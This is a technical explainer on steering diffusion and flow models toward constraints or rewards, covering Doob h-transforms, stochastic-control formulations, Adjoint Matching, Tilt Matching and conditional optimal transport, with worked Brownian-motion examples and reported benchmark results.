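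Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, prove that h is the only bounded solution with the right final values. They require h to approach those values along trajectories, but not at every fixed position. In the running example, a Brownian motion exactly at the threshold 1 has an even chance of ending above it, however little time is left, so h(t,1) stays at 1/2 instead of approaching 0 or 1. The requirement along trajectories still holds, because the probability that a trajectory ends exactly at 1 is zero.

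In one dimension, a computer can solve the backward equation on a grid almost instantly. With 100 grid points per coordinate, a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image would need 10¹⁵⁶⁸ points. Practical methods therefore approximate h or its gradient without a grid.

### Steering the normal variable above 1

In the running example we can write everything down. From position x at time t, the endpoint of the Brownian motion is normal with mean x and variance 1 − t, so

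h(t,x) = Φ((x − 1)/√(1 − t)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The base drift is zero and g is 1, so the drift of the conditioned process is just the derivative of log h. To find it, write h as the integral of the endpoint's density over all y above 1. Differentiating that density with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/(1 − t). Dividing the result by h gives

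∇ log h(t,x) = (m − x)/(1 − t),

where m is the average endpoint of the unsteered runs that pass through x at time t and end above 1. The drift is the speed that would carry the trajectory from x to m in the time that remains.

| Time t | Position x | Chance of success h | Average successful endpoint m | Added drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.159 | 1.525 | 1.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.282 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
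| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.159 | 1.05 | 15.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.999 | 1.30 | 0.04 |

At the start, m is the mean of the conditioned law, which explains the drift of 1.525. A trajectory at 0.9 when t = 0.99 has the same chance of success as at the start, but only a hundredth of the time left. Its remaining movement is typically a tenth as large, so the drift is ten times as strong. A trajectory at 1.3 at that time is almost certain to succeed and gets almost no push.

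If the reward is instead linear in the output, tilting the base law by exp(1.525·x) produces a drift of 1.525 at every position and time. The conditioned process has the same average drift over its trajectories at every time, but its drift is large on trajectories that would otherwise fail to meet the condition and close to zero on those already on course to meet it.

### The conditioned score

The same correction appears when we look at the noisy samples at one moment instead of following a trajectory. Bayes' rule gives the density at time t of the samples that will end in E:

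pₜ(x|E) = pₜ(x)·h(t,x)/P(E).

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant P(E) and leaves

∇ log pₜ(x|E) = s(t,x) + ∇ log h(t,x).

The conditioned score is the base score plus the correction. The sampler multiplies the score by g², which gives the same drift as the one derived above. At x = 0.5 and t = 0.25 in the running example, the base score is −2 and the correction is 1.38, so the conditioned score is −0.62. It points towards x = 0.38, where the conditioned density peaks at that time.

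*Variance-Tilted Diffusion Models for Diverse Sampling* (2026) derives this split for any non-negative weight w on the finished sample. The function h(t,x) is then the expected weight of a sample that is at x at time t, and the average weight replaces P(E). With w = exp(r/λ), the transform samples from the tilted law.

For a diffusion model whose noisy samples are xₜ = aₜ·z + bₜ·ε, Jaiswal and Farooque also write the correction as a difference between two averages of the clean sample z:

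∇ log h(t,x) = (aₜ/bₜ²)·( E[z | xₜ = x, z in E] − E[z | xₜ = x] ).

If a noisy picture could still become a cat or a dog and the constraint requires a cat, the average of all the possible clean pictures is a blur of both animals, and the average of those that satisfy the constraint is a blur of cats. The correction points from the unconstrained average to the constrained one. In *Supervised Guidance Training for Infinite-Dimensional Diffusion Models*, Baker, Denker and Frellsen (2026) prove a version of this for models that generate whole functions, such as the unknown coefficients of a physical equation. Both averages still exist in that setting, even though ordinary densities do not.

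The split also relates steering methods that engineers had developed separately, often by analogy or trial and error. Didi, Vargas and colleagues classify many of these methods by how they obtain h in *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* (2023). Some train a network to supply the correction, and others replace the unknown distribution of the clean sample with a normal distribution. They could not say how one popular method, which overwrites the known part of a noisy sample at every step, fits the framework.

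### The starting noise

The formula for pₜ(x|E) also holds at t = 0, so the starting noise must have density p₀(x)·h(0,x)/P(E). This requirement has no effect in the running example because all its trajectories start at the same point. In the coin example, we can treat the first toss as the starting noise. If it stayed fair and we conditioned only the later tosses, every sequence would still succeed, but THH would come up half the time instead of a quarter.

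Mirafzali and Marinescu state the transform with a reweighted starting distribution, as do Jaiswal and Farooque. The February 2026 version of Guo and colleagues' theorem instead starts the conditioned process from ordinary noise, which is exact only if h(0,x) is the same for every starting point x. Their proof weights whole trajectories by success, which also changes the distribution of starting points.

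The conditioned process can start from ordinary noise if the noising process erases the clean sample completely. The starting noise then carries no information about the outcome, so h(0,x) equals P(E) for every x. Otherwise, failing to reweight the starting noise by h(0,x) introduces an error, and Jaiswal and Farooque's bound on that error grows in proportion to 1/P(E).

### Why h varies little at high noise

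If h is flat at pure noise, it must be nearly flat shortly afterwards. The variance of the forecast h(t,Xₜ) over unsteered samples measures how much the forecast differs between samples. This variance can only grow during generation, because each step adds information about the outcome. It reaches P(E)·(1 − P(E)) at the end, when every forecast is 0 or 1.

Jaiswal and Farooque bound this variance using the mutual information I between the clean sample and the noisy one. This is the KL divergence of their joint law from the law they would have if they were independent. For samples with d coordinates and average squared length M,

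Var[h(t,Xₜ)] ≤ √(I/2), with I ≤ (d/2)·log(1 + aₜ²·M/(bₜ²·d)).

The bound goes to zero as the signal weight aₜ does, but it is loose. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1/4, so the bound is informative only when I is below 1/8. For a picture with 784 pixels and an average squared brightness of 1, the signal weight must be less than about 1.8 per cent of the noise weight.

They measured a decline over a much wider range on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the constraint that the digit be a 3. From step 100 to step 900 of the 1,000 noising steps, the variance of h fell by a factor of 492 and the average length of the guidance term fell from 2.32 to 0.225. Such a decline is unavoidable for the exact correction, because the formula with the two averages limits its length to D·aₜ/bₜ² if no two clean samples are more than a distance D apart.

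Very noisy samples therefore contain little information about how to steer them, whichever method one uses to estimate h. In the running example, the drift does not fade towards the start, because the Brownian motion starts from a known point rather than pure noise. But the forecasts are still almost equal early on. Their variance is 0.006 at t = 0.1, compared with 0.134 at the end.

### Why a noiseless flow cannot be conditioned this way

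Without noise in the dynamics, a trajectory's starting point determines its end, so h(t,x) is 1 at points whose path leads into E and 0 at all others. The noiseless trajectories of the running example grow in proportion to √t, so h is 1 above √t and 0 below it. The gradient of log h is zero where h is 1, and log h is minus infinity where h is 0. The factor g² in front of the correction is also zero. Conditioning then acts only on the starting noise, by keeping the starting points that lead into E and discarding the rest, which is rejection sampling when done by trial.

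A flow model can still use the correction. *h-Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an image-editing method, first constructs a noisy process with the same distribution at each time as the flow. It then conditions that process and converts the result back into a flow. The new velocity is the old one plus ½·g²·∇ log h, where g and h are those of the noisy process. For the common design with aₜ = t and bₜ = 1 − t, *h-Flow* uses g² = 2(1 − t)/t.

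In the running example, this raises the velocity at x = 0.5 and t = 0.25 from 1 to 1.69. The old trajectory through that point ended at 1, and the new one ends above 1. With the right starting distribution and an exact h, the new flow produces the conditioned law along new trajectories rather than by selecting the old flow's successful ones.

### A target that is a single point

Some constraints fix the finished sample, or part of it, exactly. A single target value z has probability zero, so h can no longer be the probability of reaching it. Instead, h(t,x) is the density of the finished sample at z, given that the trajectory is at x at time t. For Brownian motion, the logarithm of this density is −(z − x)²/(2(1 − t)) plus terms that do not depend on x, so the added drift is

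(z − x)/(1 − t).

The resulting process is called a Brownian bridge. With z = 1, its drift is 1 at the start and 10 at x = 0.9 when t = 0.99. Shortly before the end, a typical trajectory is about √(1 − t) away from the target, so its drift is about 1/√(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. When the target is the whole region above 1, only trajectories near the threshold have such large drifts, and the fraction of trajectories that do shrinks to zero.

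Learning this correction is also harder. Many methods use the gradient of the final reward, and a reward that is infinite at one point and zero elsewhere has no usable gradient. Pidstrigach, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning Diffusions Using Malliavin Calculus*, avoid the problem with integration by parts. For functions G and f that vanish at infinity,

∫ G′(x)·f(x) dx = −∫ G(x)·f′(x) dx,

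so we can move the derivative from an irregular function G to a smooth function f. The formula (m − x)/(1 − t) came from the same idea, since we differentiated the normal density of the endpoint and never the jump at the threshold.

Most diffusions have no explicit endpoint density to differentiate. Malliavin calculus extends integration by parts to whole random paths by differentiating with respect to the small bursts of noise that drive them. For a process with noise strength 1, the simplest version of Pidstrigach and colleagues' result says that ∇ log h(t,x) is the average of

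Sₜ = (1/(1 − t))·∫ₜ¹ Jᵣᵀ dWᵣ

over the base model's runs that pass through x at time t and hit the target. The matrix Jᵣ records how much a small displacement at time t changes the position at a later time r. For Brownian motion a displacement persists unchanged, so Jᵣ is 1, the integral is X₁ − x, and the formula gives the bridge drift again.

Pidstrigach and colleagues train a network by simulating the base process, recording where each run ends, and fitting the network to predict Sₜ from the time, the position and that endpoint. Each run is a training example for the endpoint it reached, so every run is useful and one network can be used for all targets. But endpoints that the base process seldom reaches are still rare in the training data.

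They tested the method on a particle in a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and 1. The task was to generate paths that end at −1. None of 1,000 unsteered runs that started at 1 crossed to the other valley. The noise increments in Sₜ can be weighted in many ways that change its variance but not its average. The version that used only the noise from the last time step was one of the two least accurate, which the researchers say matches their experience elsewhere.

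In a second test, they conditioned a random process that deforms shapes to end at a given circle. The error was 0.085, slightly lower than one earlier method's 0.090 and much lower than another's 0.498. They also took an image model that generates pictures of clothing and conditioned it on the exact pixels in the top-left quarter of a picture, without having to treat those pixels as noisy. Once trained, the network accepts any top-left quarter as the target.

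## The same correction as a stochastic control problem

The h-transform adds the drift that brings every run into E with the least control effort, so solving the stochastic control problem gives the same formula. The control version is useful in practice because its objective can be used to train a network to learn the drift, even when nobody can compute h.

Suppose we add a control u, a function of time and position, to the base sampler:

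dXₜ = [ μ(t,Xₜ) + g(t)·u(t,Xₜ) ] dt + g(t) dWₜ.

As before, μ is the base model's drift and g its noise strength. The factor g in front of u measures the push in units of the noise. We pay ½|u|² per unit of time while the run lasts and a terminal cost ψ(X₁) when it ends, and we look for the control that minimizes the average of

½·∫₀¹ |u(t,Xₜ)|² dt + ψ(X₁).

To favour a high reward, set ψ = −r/λ. To require the event E, set ψ to 0 inside E and to infinity outside.

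### Why the running cost is a KL divergence

Over a short time Δ, the base sampler draws its next position from a normal distribution with variance g²Δ, and the control shifts the mean by Δ·g·u. Two normal distributions with equal variance have a KL divergence equal to the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. For this step, that is (Δ·g·|u|)²/(2g²Δ) = ½|u|²·Δ. The log-ratio of two path probabilities is the sum of the log-ratios of their steps, so the divergences of the steps add up. If Q is the path law of the controlled process and P that of the base model, and both start from the same point, then

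KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ½·∫₀¹ |u(t,Xₜ)|² dt ].

Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. Along a controlled trajectory, the log-ratio of Q to P is ∫ u·dW + ½∫|u|² dt. Each increment of W is independent of the control applied to it, so the first integral averages to zero. (The theorem requires that u does not become too large too often.)

The average total cost is therefore KL(Q‖P) + E_Q[ψ(X₁)]. This is the earlier trade-off between reward and divergence, applied to whole trajectories instead of finished samples, and the same algebra solves it. Let h(t,x) be the average of exp(−ψ(X₁)) over base runs that pass through x at time t, and let P* be the base path law reweighted by exp(−ψ(X₁)) and rescaled. From a starting point x₀,

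average cost of u = −log h(0,x₀) + KL(Q‖P*).

The optimal control makes Q equal to P*, which for a hard event is the base path law conditioned on E. For any other control, the objective exceeds its minimum by the divergence of Q from P*.

### From the value function to the h-function

The value function V(t,x) is the least expected remaining cost from position x at time t. The argument above applies from any position and time, so V = −log h. Control theorists usually find V by solving a differential equation, which also gives the control directly.

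Over a short step, we pay ½|u|²Δ and then face the value at the next position. Expanding the average of that value with Itô's formula gives

0 = min over u of { ½|u|² + ∂V/∂t + (μ + g·u)·∇V + ½g²·∇²V }.

The minimum is at u = −g·∇V, so we should push in the direction in which the remaining cost falls fastest. Putting this back gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

∂V/∂t + μ·∇V + ½g²·∇²V − ½g²·|∇V|² = 0, with V(1,x) = ψ(x).

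The squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear. If we substitute V = −log h, the term ½g²·∇²V becomes −½g²·∇²h/h + ½g²·|∇h|²/h², and its second part cancels the squared gradient. After multiplying by −h, what remains is

∂h/∂t + μ·∇h + ½g²·∇²h = 0,

the linear backward equation of the h-transform. The optimal control is u = g·∇log h, which adds g²·∇log h to the drift, exactly as Doob's transform does. The cancellation depends on charging for the control in units of the noise.

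### An infinite penalty with a finite cost

If the terminal cost is infinite outside E, a control that fails even once in a billion runs has an infinite average cost. A finite penalty permits some failures. In the running example, a penalty of 5 outside E gives the pass/fail tilt with λ = 0.2. Control engineers also enforce constraints by other methods, such as barrier functions, which may not preserve the relative probabilities inside E.

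The usual proof, based on the differential equation, fails when the penalty is infinite. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024), for example, assumes that the value function is smooth and grows no faster than a polynomial. The KL divergence argument still works because h is the probability of ending in E.

In the running example, the least average cost is V(0,0) = −log 0.1587 = 1.84 nats, which equals the KL divergence of the conditioned law from the base law. A constant drift of 1.525 would have a cost of ½ × 1.525² = 1.16 nats. The optimal drift has the same average, and its variation between trajectories accounts for the remaining 0.68 nats. The total is finite even though the drift can become very large near the threshold at the end of the run. The last hundredth of the run contributes about 0.14 nats on average.

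A control that instead makes the finished samples uniform between 1 and 2 gives a process whose KL divergence from the uncontrolled one is at least 2.09 nats. The Schrödinger bridge problem is to find the control that minimizes this divergence for prescribed starting and final distributions.

### Bias from a random start

Every trajectory in the running example starts at 0, but an image model starts from random noise, which the control cannot change. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) show in *Adjoint Matching* that the optimal control can then produce the wrong distribution, an error they call the initial value function bias. The coin example had the same problem when the first toss stayed fair.

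For example, suppose X₀ is normal with mean 0 and variance ½, and the Brownian motion adds another ½, so that the finished sample is still standard normal. A run that starts one standard deviation below 0 ends above 1 with probability 0.8 per cent, and one that starts one standard deviation above 0 does so with probability 34 per cent. The higher start is therefore 43 times as common as the lower one among successful base runs, whereas a control that cannot change the start brings both into E equally often.

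In general, the controlled process multiplies the base probability of a successful trajectory by 1/h(0,X₀) instead of the constant 1/P(E). Trajectories that start where success is unlikely get too much weight, and they tend to end just past the threshold. Numerical integration gives a mean of 1.354 instead of 1.525, even though every sample exceeds 1. The control effort is also larger, at 2.96 nats on average, because the control must steer so many of these trajectories past the threshold.

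Less noise during the run makes the bias worse. If the sampler adds no noise, a control scaled by the noise has no effect. Language models avoid this bias because every answer to a prompt starts from the same text.

### Learning the start

One remedy is to let the starting distribution change as well. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues proposed this in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024), and Tang gives a rigorous treatment. If the start has distribution ν instead of the base model's p₀, the divergence between the path laws becomes

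KL(Q‖P) = KL(ν‖p₀) + E_Q[ ½·∫₀¹ |u|² dt ].

We can then solve the problem in two steps. We first find the best control from each starting point x, which gives the value function V(0,x). We then choose ν to minimize the average of V(0,x) plus KL(ν‖p₀). This is again a reward with a KL penalty, so the optimal ν is a tilted version of p₀, with density proportional to p₀(x)·exp(−V(0,x)) = p₀(x)·h(0,x). These are the weights that the h-transform requires, and Tang proves that the finished samples then follow the target tilted law.

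In the example with a random start, the learned start has mean 0.76. Moving it there accounts for 0.64 nats and the control accounts for 1.20, for a total of 1.84 again. In an image model, however, p₀·h(0,x) is a new distribution over pure noise, and engineers have to train an additional model to sample from it.

### Noise that erases the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead remove the need for a special start by choosing the noise strength during training so that the sampler is memoryless, which means that its starting noise and finished sample are independent. Then h(0,x) equals P(E) for every x, as it does when noising erases the clean sample completely, so the control conditions exactly from ordinary noise.

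For a model whose noisy samples are aₜ·z + bₜ·ε, the memoryless schedule is

g(t)² = 2bₜ·( bₜ·aₜ′/aₜ − bₜ′ ),

where the primes denote derivatives in time. To prove that it works, follow the process backwards from a finished sample z. With this g, the backward process only shrinks the sample at the rate aₜ′/aₜ and adds fresh Gaussian noise, so its position at time t is aₜ·z plus independent noise of standard deviation bₜ. As t goes to 0, so does aₜ, and the position becomes pure noise that is independent of z. Generation is this process in reverse and has the same distribution of whole trajectories, so its start and its finish are also independent.

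With any other noise strength, the backward process has an additional score term. This term can preserve information about z, and in the noiseless flow it preserves all of that information.

With aₜ = t and bₜ = 1 − t, the schedule is g² = 2(1 − t)/t, as in *h-Flow*. It falls to zero at t = 1 and is infinite at t = 0, so implementations shift it slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

| Process for the running example | KL cost of changing the start | Average control cost | Mean of the samples |
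|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion from 0 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.525 |
| Random start, unweighted | 0 | 2.96 | 1.354 |
| Random start, learned | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.525 |
| Memoryless process | 0 | 1.84 | 1.525 |

Stronger noise can also make a sampler memoryless, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this schedule lets users change the noise after training. Under it, the optimal control equals g times the difference between the tilted law's score and the base score. The trained network therefore supplies the tilted law's score, which works in any sampler. Engineers can train with heavy noise and then generate images with the fast noiseless flow.

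### Adjoint Matching

The most direct way to find the control is to simulate a run, compute its cost and differentiate that cost with respect to the network's parameters through every sampling step. This either takes a lot of memory or requires solving another equation backwards in time, and researchers have reported that it can be unstable. Another approach fits the network to estimates of the optimal control, weighting runs by how likely they would be under that control. The variance of these weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules the method out for images.

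Adjoint Matching also fits the network to a target, but without weights. It uses the relation u = −g·∇V. The network does not know V, but it can learn from the slope of the cost along individual runs. Training starts from a copy of the base model and repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of trajectories with the current model and the memoryless schedule.
2. At each finished image X₁, compute the gradient of the reward and set ã₁ = −∇r(X₁), with any scaling of the reward included in r.
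3. Carry this vector back along the trajectory with the rule ã(t−Δ) = ã(t) + Δ·(∇μ)ᵀ·ã(t), where ∇μ is the matrix of derivatives of the base drift at Xₜ.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared distance between u(t,Xₜ) and −g(t)·ã(t), treating the trajectory and ã as fixed data.

The vector −ã(t) measures how the reward would change if we displaced the image slightly at time t and the base drift carried the displacement forward. The exact slope of the cost under the current control also includes terms with derivatives of the control. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave them out and call the result the lean adjoint. Leaving them out saves computation and can reduce the noise in the target. They prove that the optimal control is the only control for which the average training gradient is zero.

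In the running example, the base drift is zero, so ã stays constant along each run. With the reward 1.525·x, the target for u is 1.525 at every position, which is already the exact answer. With a pass/fail reward, the gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the target is zero and the network learns no correction. Using Adjoint Matching for a hard constraint therefore requires first replacing the constraint with a smooth score.

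Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model that generates 512 by 512 pixel images. The reward was a constant multiple of the score from ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. They fine-tuned the model three times, each time on 40,000 prompts, and evaluated each run on 1,000 other prompts. The table gives results for noiseless sampling. ClipScore measures agreement with the prompt, HPSv2 is a preference model that was not used in training, and diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt.

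| Method | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Direct differentiation (continuous adjoint), multiplier 12,500 | −0.25 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, multiplier 1,000 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, multiplier 12,500 | 0.78 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 differentiates the reward through only the last sampling step and has no KL penalty, so users have to stop training before the pictures deteriorate. It reached the highest score on the reward used for training. Adjoint Matching with the larger multiplier did about as well on HPSv2 and slightly better on ClipScore, and produced clearly more varied pictures. Adjoint Matching also improved far more than direct differentiation in about the same training time, although both minimize the same objective.

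These results do not show that the trained model samples from the tilted law. Restricting the base model to its best one-in-a-million pictures for a prompt incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats, which at a multiplier of 12,500 equals only 0.0011 points of ImageReward. The exact tilted law must therefore have an average reward no more than 0.0011 below the one-in-a-million threshold. The trained model's average of 0.78 is probably well below that, since DRaFT-1 reached 1.25. The pictures may therefore be varied partly because training ended before the model reached its target.

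### Training without reward gradients

Many rewards, such as the output of a program that counts the objects in a picture, have no useful gradient. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) describe a method that doesn't need one in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026). They gradually increase the strength c of the tilt exp(c·r) from 0 to 1 and work out how the velocity of a flow model must change as c increases.

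With aₜ = t and bₜ = 1 − t, the velocity of a flow at x is the average of z − ε over the pairs of clean sample and noise that mix to give x. For the tilted law, each pair gets the weight exp(c·r(z)):

v_c(t,x) = E[ (z − ε)·exp(c·r(z)) | xₜ = x ] / E[ exp(c·r(z)) | xₜ = x ].

Differentiating with respect to c gives

∂v_c/∂c = Cov( z − ε, r(z) | xₜ = x ),

where the covariance is under the law already tilted by c. The velocity changes in the directions that go with higher rewards. For a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the covariance is h(1 − h) times the difference between the average velocities towards passing and failing samples, where h is the current chance of passing. The training signal is therefore strongest where the outcome is most uncertain.

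In each round, the current model generates samples, a program computes their rewards, and the trainer mixes them with fresh noise to make new training pairs. Moving the velocity a small step along the covariance gives an approximate update. Potaptchik and colleagues prefer an implicit version that has no error from the size of the step δ. It seeks the velocity v for which

E[ exp(δ·r(z))·( v(t,x) − (z − ε) ) | xₜ = x ] = 0.

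Ordinary flow matching can also give the same velocity if examples are weighted by exp(δ·r). Potaptchik and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the gradients of their version have no more variance than those of weighted flow matching, because their version uses the old velocity as a baseline and learns only the change. For a hard event, the weights become 1 inside E and 0 outside. Weighted flow matching then amounts to training a new model on the accepted outputs of rejection sampling, which takes an average of 1/P(E) draws per example.

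Tilt Matching has no initial value function bias. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that its velocity gives the noiseless version of the h-transformed process whose noise strength matches the memoryless schedule.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, on ImageReward with a multiplier of 1 raised the average reward from 0.19 to 0.45 with Tilt Matching and to 0.22 with Adjoint Matching. The two methods have the same target in this test, so at least one missed it. With a multiplier of 100, Adjoint Matching reached a reward of 0.79. Its diversity was 0.336, compared with 0.338 for Tilt Matching and 0.385 for the base model, so it gained more reward for a similar loss of diversity.

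The results were stronger in molecular physics, where the target density is known up to a constant. For 13 particles that attract one another when far apart and repel when close, the distance between the generated and true energy distributions was 0.88, compared with 1.99 for the next best method. For 55 particles, the lead was proportionally smaller, at 26.4 compared with 28.1.

Reinforcement learning also needs only the value of the reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that their control problem is the continuous-time limit of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which means many reinforcement learning algorithms apply to it. One of these, Flow-GRPO, replaces the noiseless flow with a noisy process so that each sampling step has a computable probability. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that Flow-GRPO raised an image model's accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match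 their prompts, from 63 to 95 per cent. They also describe a trust-region method, which limits how much each round of training can change the path law. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method matched Adjoint Matching with fewer simulated trajectories because it could reuse old ones.

### Control without noise

The memoryless schedule adds enormous noise early in sampling, but most users of flow models generate images without adding any. *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the noise and adds the control directly to the flow's velocity. The method also carries the reward gradient back through only the last few sampling steps and allows penalties other than the square of the control, such as its fourth or sixth power.

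The shortened backward pass accounts for most of the savings. On FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with 4 billion parameters, a training update took 345 seconds with all 20 steps and 32 seconds with one. The base model scored 0.290 on HPSv2, the reward used for training. Training with all 20 steps raised the score to 0.382, and training with one step raised it to 0.413. DRaFT-1 reached 0.458, but its pictures covered much less of the base model's range, scoring 0.08 on a measure of coverage compared with 0.38 for the one-step version.

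Removing the noise made less difference. In tests on a smaller model, SiT-XL/2, with a squared penalty and the backward pass limited to 10 of 50 steps, the noisy version scored 0.319 on HPSv2 and the noiseless version 0.316. The case for using only the last steps is mainly empirical. For normal distributions, Guo, Sheng and colleagues calculate that the control is strongest at t = σ²/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the starting noise. For the usual σ = 1, that is halfway through the run.

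Without noise, the penalty on the control is no longer a KL divergence, and Guo, Sheng and colleagues state that their method does not sample exactly from the tilted law. In the running example, suppose a noiseless flow produces standard normal samples and the penalty is the square of the added velocity. The control that meets the constraint with the smallest penalty moves samples as little as possible, so every run that would have ended below 1 ends exactly at 1. All samples then satisfy the constraint if the boundary is included, but 84 per cent of them lie on that boundary, and the mean is 1.08 instead of 1.525.

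## Optimal transport, Schrödinger bridges and how they differ from conditioning

An event E and a base law determine the conditioned law P(·|E), but not which base sample should turn into which conditioned sample. In optimal transport, both distributions are given and we look for the pairing that moves the samples least. If we instead fix only the event and minimize the movement into it, the samples pile up on its boundary, as they did under the noiseless control with a squared penalty.

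### The map that moves samples least

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. In its modern form, we look among all maps T that turn samples of a law μ into samples of a law ν for the one that minimizes the mean squared displacement,

E[ |T(X) − X|² ], with X drawn from μ.

The square root of the minimum is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the laws. Yann Brenier proved that if μ has a density and both laws have finite variance, exactly one map is optimal, and it is the gradient of a convex function. On the line, such a map never decreases, so it keeps the samples in order. Keeping them in order is optimal because, for two samples a < b and two destinations c < d, sending a to d and b to c makes the total squared displacement 2(b − a)(d − c) larger than sending a to c and b to d.

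Keeping the order determines the map. A base sample x has a fraction Φ(x) of the base law below it, so T(x) must have the same fraction of the conditioned law below it. When we condition a standard normal variable to exceed 1, this gives

T(x) = Φ⁻¹(0.8413 + 0.1587·Φ(x)).

The map sends −1 to 1.11, 0 to 1.41 and 1 to 1.96. It also moves samples that already satisfy the constraint. A sample at 1.5 goes to 2.30, because the 84 per cent of samples that start below 1 must land between 1 and 2.30.

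The table compares this map with other ways of getting every sample above 1. Projection sends each sample x to the nearest point of E, which is max(x, 1). For the h-transform, we run the conditioned process with the same noise as an unsteered run and compare the two endpoints. Redrawing keeps the samples that are already above 1 and replaces the others with new draws from the conditioned law.

| Operation | Resulting law | A base sample at 1.5 goes to | Mean squared displacement |
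|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, max(x, 1) | 84% of samples at exactly 1 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| Optimal map T(x) | Conditioned law | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| h-transform, same noise | Conditioned law | Depends on the path | 2.77 |
| Redrawing the failures | Conditioned law | 1.5 | 3.46 |
| Reversed map T(−x) | Conditioned law | 1.04 | 4.37 |

Minimizing distance and minimizing KL divergence lead to different laws. No method moves samples a shorter distance than projection, since a sample below 1 has to travel at least as far as the threshold. (Some samplers for feasibility constraints use projections between sampling steps.) But the projected law has infinite KL divergence from the base law, because it puts positive probability on the single point 1, where the base law puts none. The conditioned law has the smallest KL divergence of any law in E, and reaching it takes at least 39 per cent more squared displacement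 than projection.

A map from μ to ν may not exist. The Brownian motion in the running example starts at 0, and a function can send 0 to only one value. Leonid Kantorovich's version of the problem allows a starting point to have more than one destination. It minimizes the mean squared displacement over couplings, which are joint laws of the start X₀ and the finish X₁ under which X₀ has law μ and X₁ has law ν. When Brenier's theorem applies, the best coupling is the one given by his map.

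### Straight paths and the flow of a diffusion model

Jean-David Benamou and Brenier added time to the problem. Among all velocity fields v that carry samples from μ at time 0 to ν at time 1, the smallest possible average of ∫|v|² dt equals the squared Wasserstein distance. Under the minimizing field, every sample moves in a straight line at constant speed. For example, a sample that T sends from −1 to 1.11 has velocity 2.11 throughout.

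Straight paths are useful because a computer can follow one in a single step. In *Generative Modeling by Value-Driven Transport*, Moreno-Muñoz, Müller and Neu (2026) train a generative model on a version of this problem with a fixed number of steps. In practice, their trained models are not precise enough for one-step generation, but they can generate with as few as a tenth of the steps used in training.

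Researchers once conjectured that the noiseless flow of a diffusion model, followed from data to noise, was an optimal transport map. Mirafzali and Marinescu recount that this is true for normally distributed data but false in general. It is also true for every smooth flow on the line, where trajectories cannot cross and so keep their order. For example, in the running example's memoryless process with aₜ = t and bₜ = 1 − t, the unsteered flow returns the starting noise x unchanged, and adding the correction ½·g²·∇ log h to the velocity makes it return T(x) instead. In an image model with thousands of dimensions, the corrected flow still produces the conditioned law, but it usually moves samples farther than necessary.

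### One map for every value of a condition

Many users want to condition on a variable y, such as a class label or a measurement, whose value changes from request to request. Solving a separate transport problem for each value is expensive, and a data set may contain only one example of any given value. Conditional optimal transport learns a single map for all of them. It uses triangular maps, which take a condition y and a noise sample u and return

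(y, u) → (y, T(y, u)).

The map changes the sample but not the condition. If it turns the joint law of conditions and noise into the joint law of conditions and data, then for almost every y, T(y, ·) turns the noise into samples from the conditional law given y. For a pass/fail label in the running example, T(1, u) is the map above, and T(0, u) = Φ⁻¹(0.8413·Φ(u)) generates the samples that fail. For one-dimensional samples and any condition, Zeng and Bura (2026) identify the optimal map with the conditional quantile function in *Learning sufficient low-dimensional structures through conditional optimal transport*.

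Ordinary optimal transport between the two joint laws is unsuitable for conditional sampling because it can change the condition to reduce the distance moved. Suppose y and the data are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the noise u is standard normal and independent of y. The ordinary optimal map sends the pair (y, u) = (1, −2) to (0, −1.34), so a user who asked for y = 1 gets a sample paired with y = 0. The best triangular map keeps y fixed and replaces u with T(y, u) = 0.8y + 0.6u, which sends the same pair to (1, −0.4). Its mean squared displacement is 0.80, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary map, because it cannot change y.

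*Dynamical Conditional Optimal Transport through Simulation-Free Flows* (Kerrigan, Migliorini and Smyth, 2024) extends the Benamou–Brenier theorem to this setting. The velocity has no component in the y direction, and each sample moves in a straight line within its own condition. Their training method pairs noise with data through an approximately optimal triangular coupling, then fits the velocity by flow matching. It was competitive with other conditional transport methods on problems that included inferring the parameters of a predator–prey model and recovering an unknown function in an equation for flow through porous ground. One of their theorems assumes that the optimal map never sends two points to the same place. Zeng and Bura remove this assumption for squared distance when the noise is independent of the condition.

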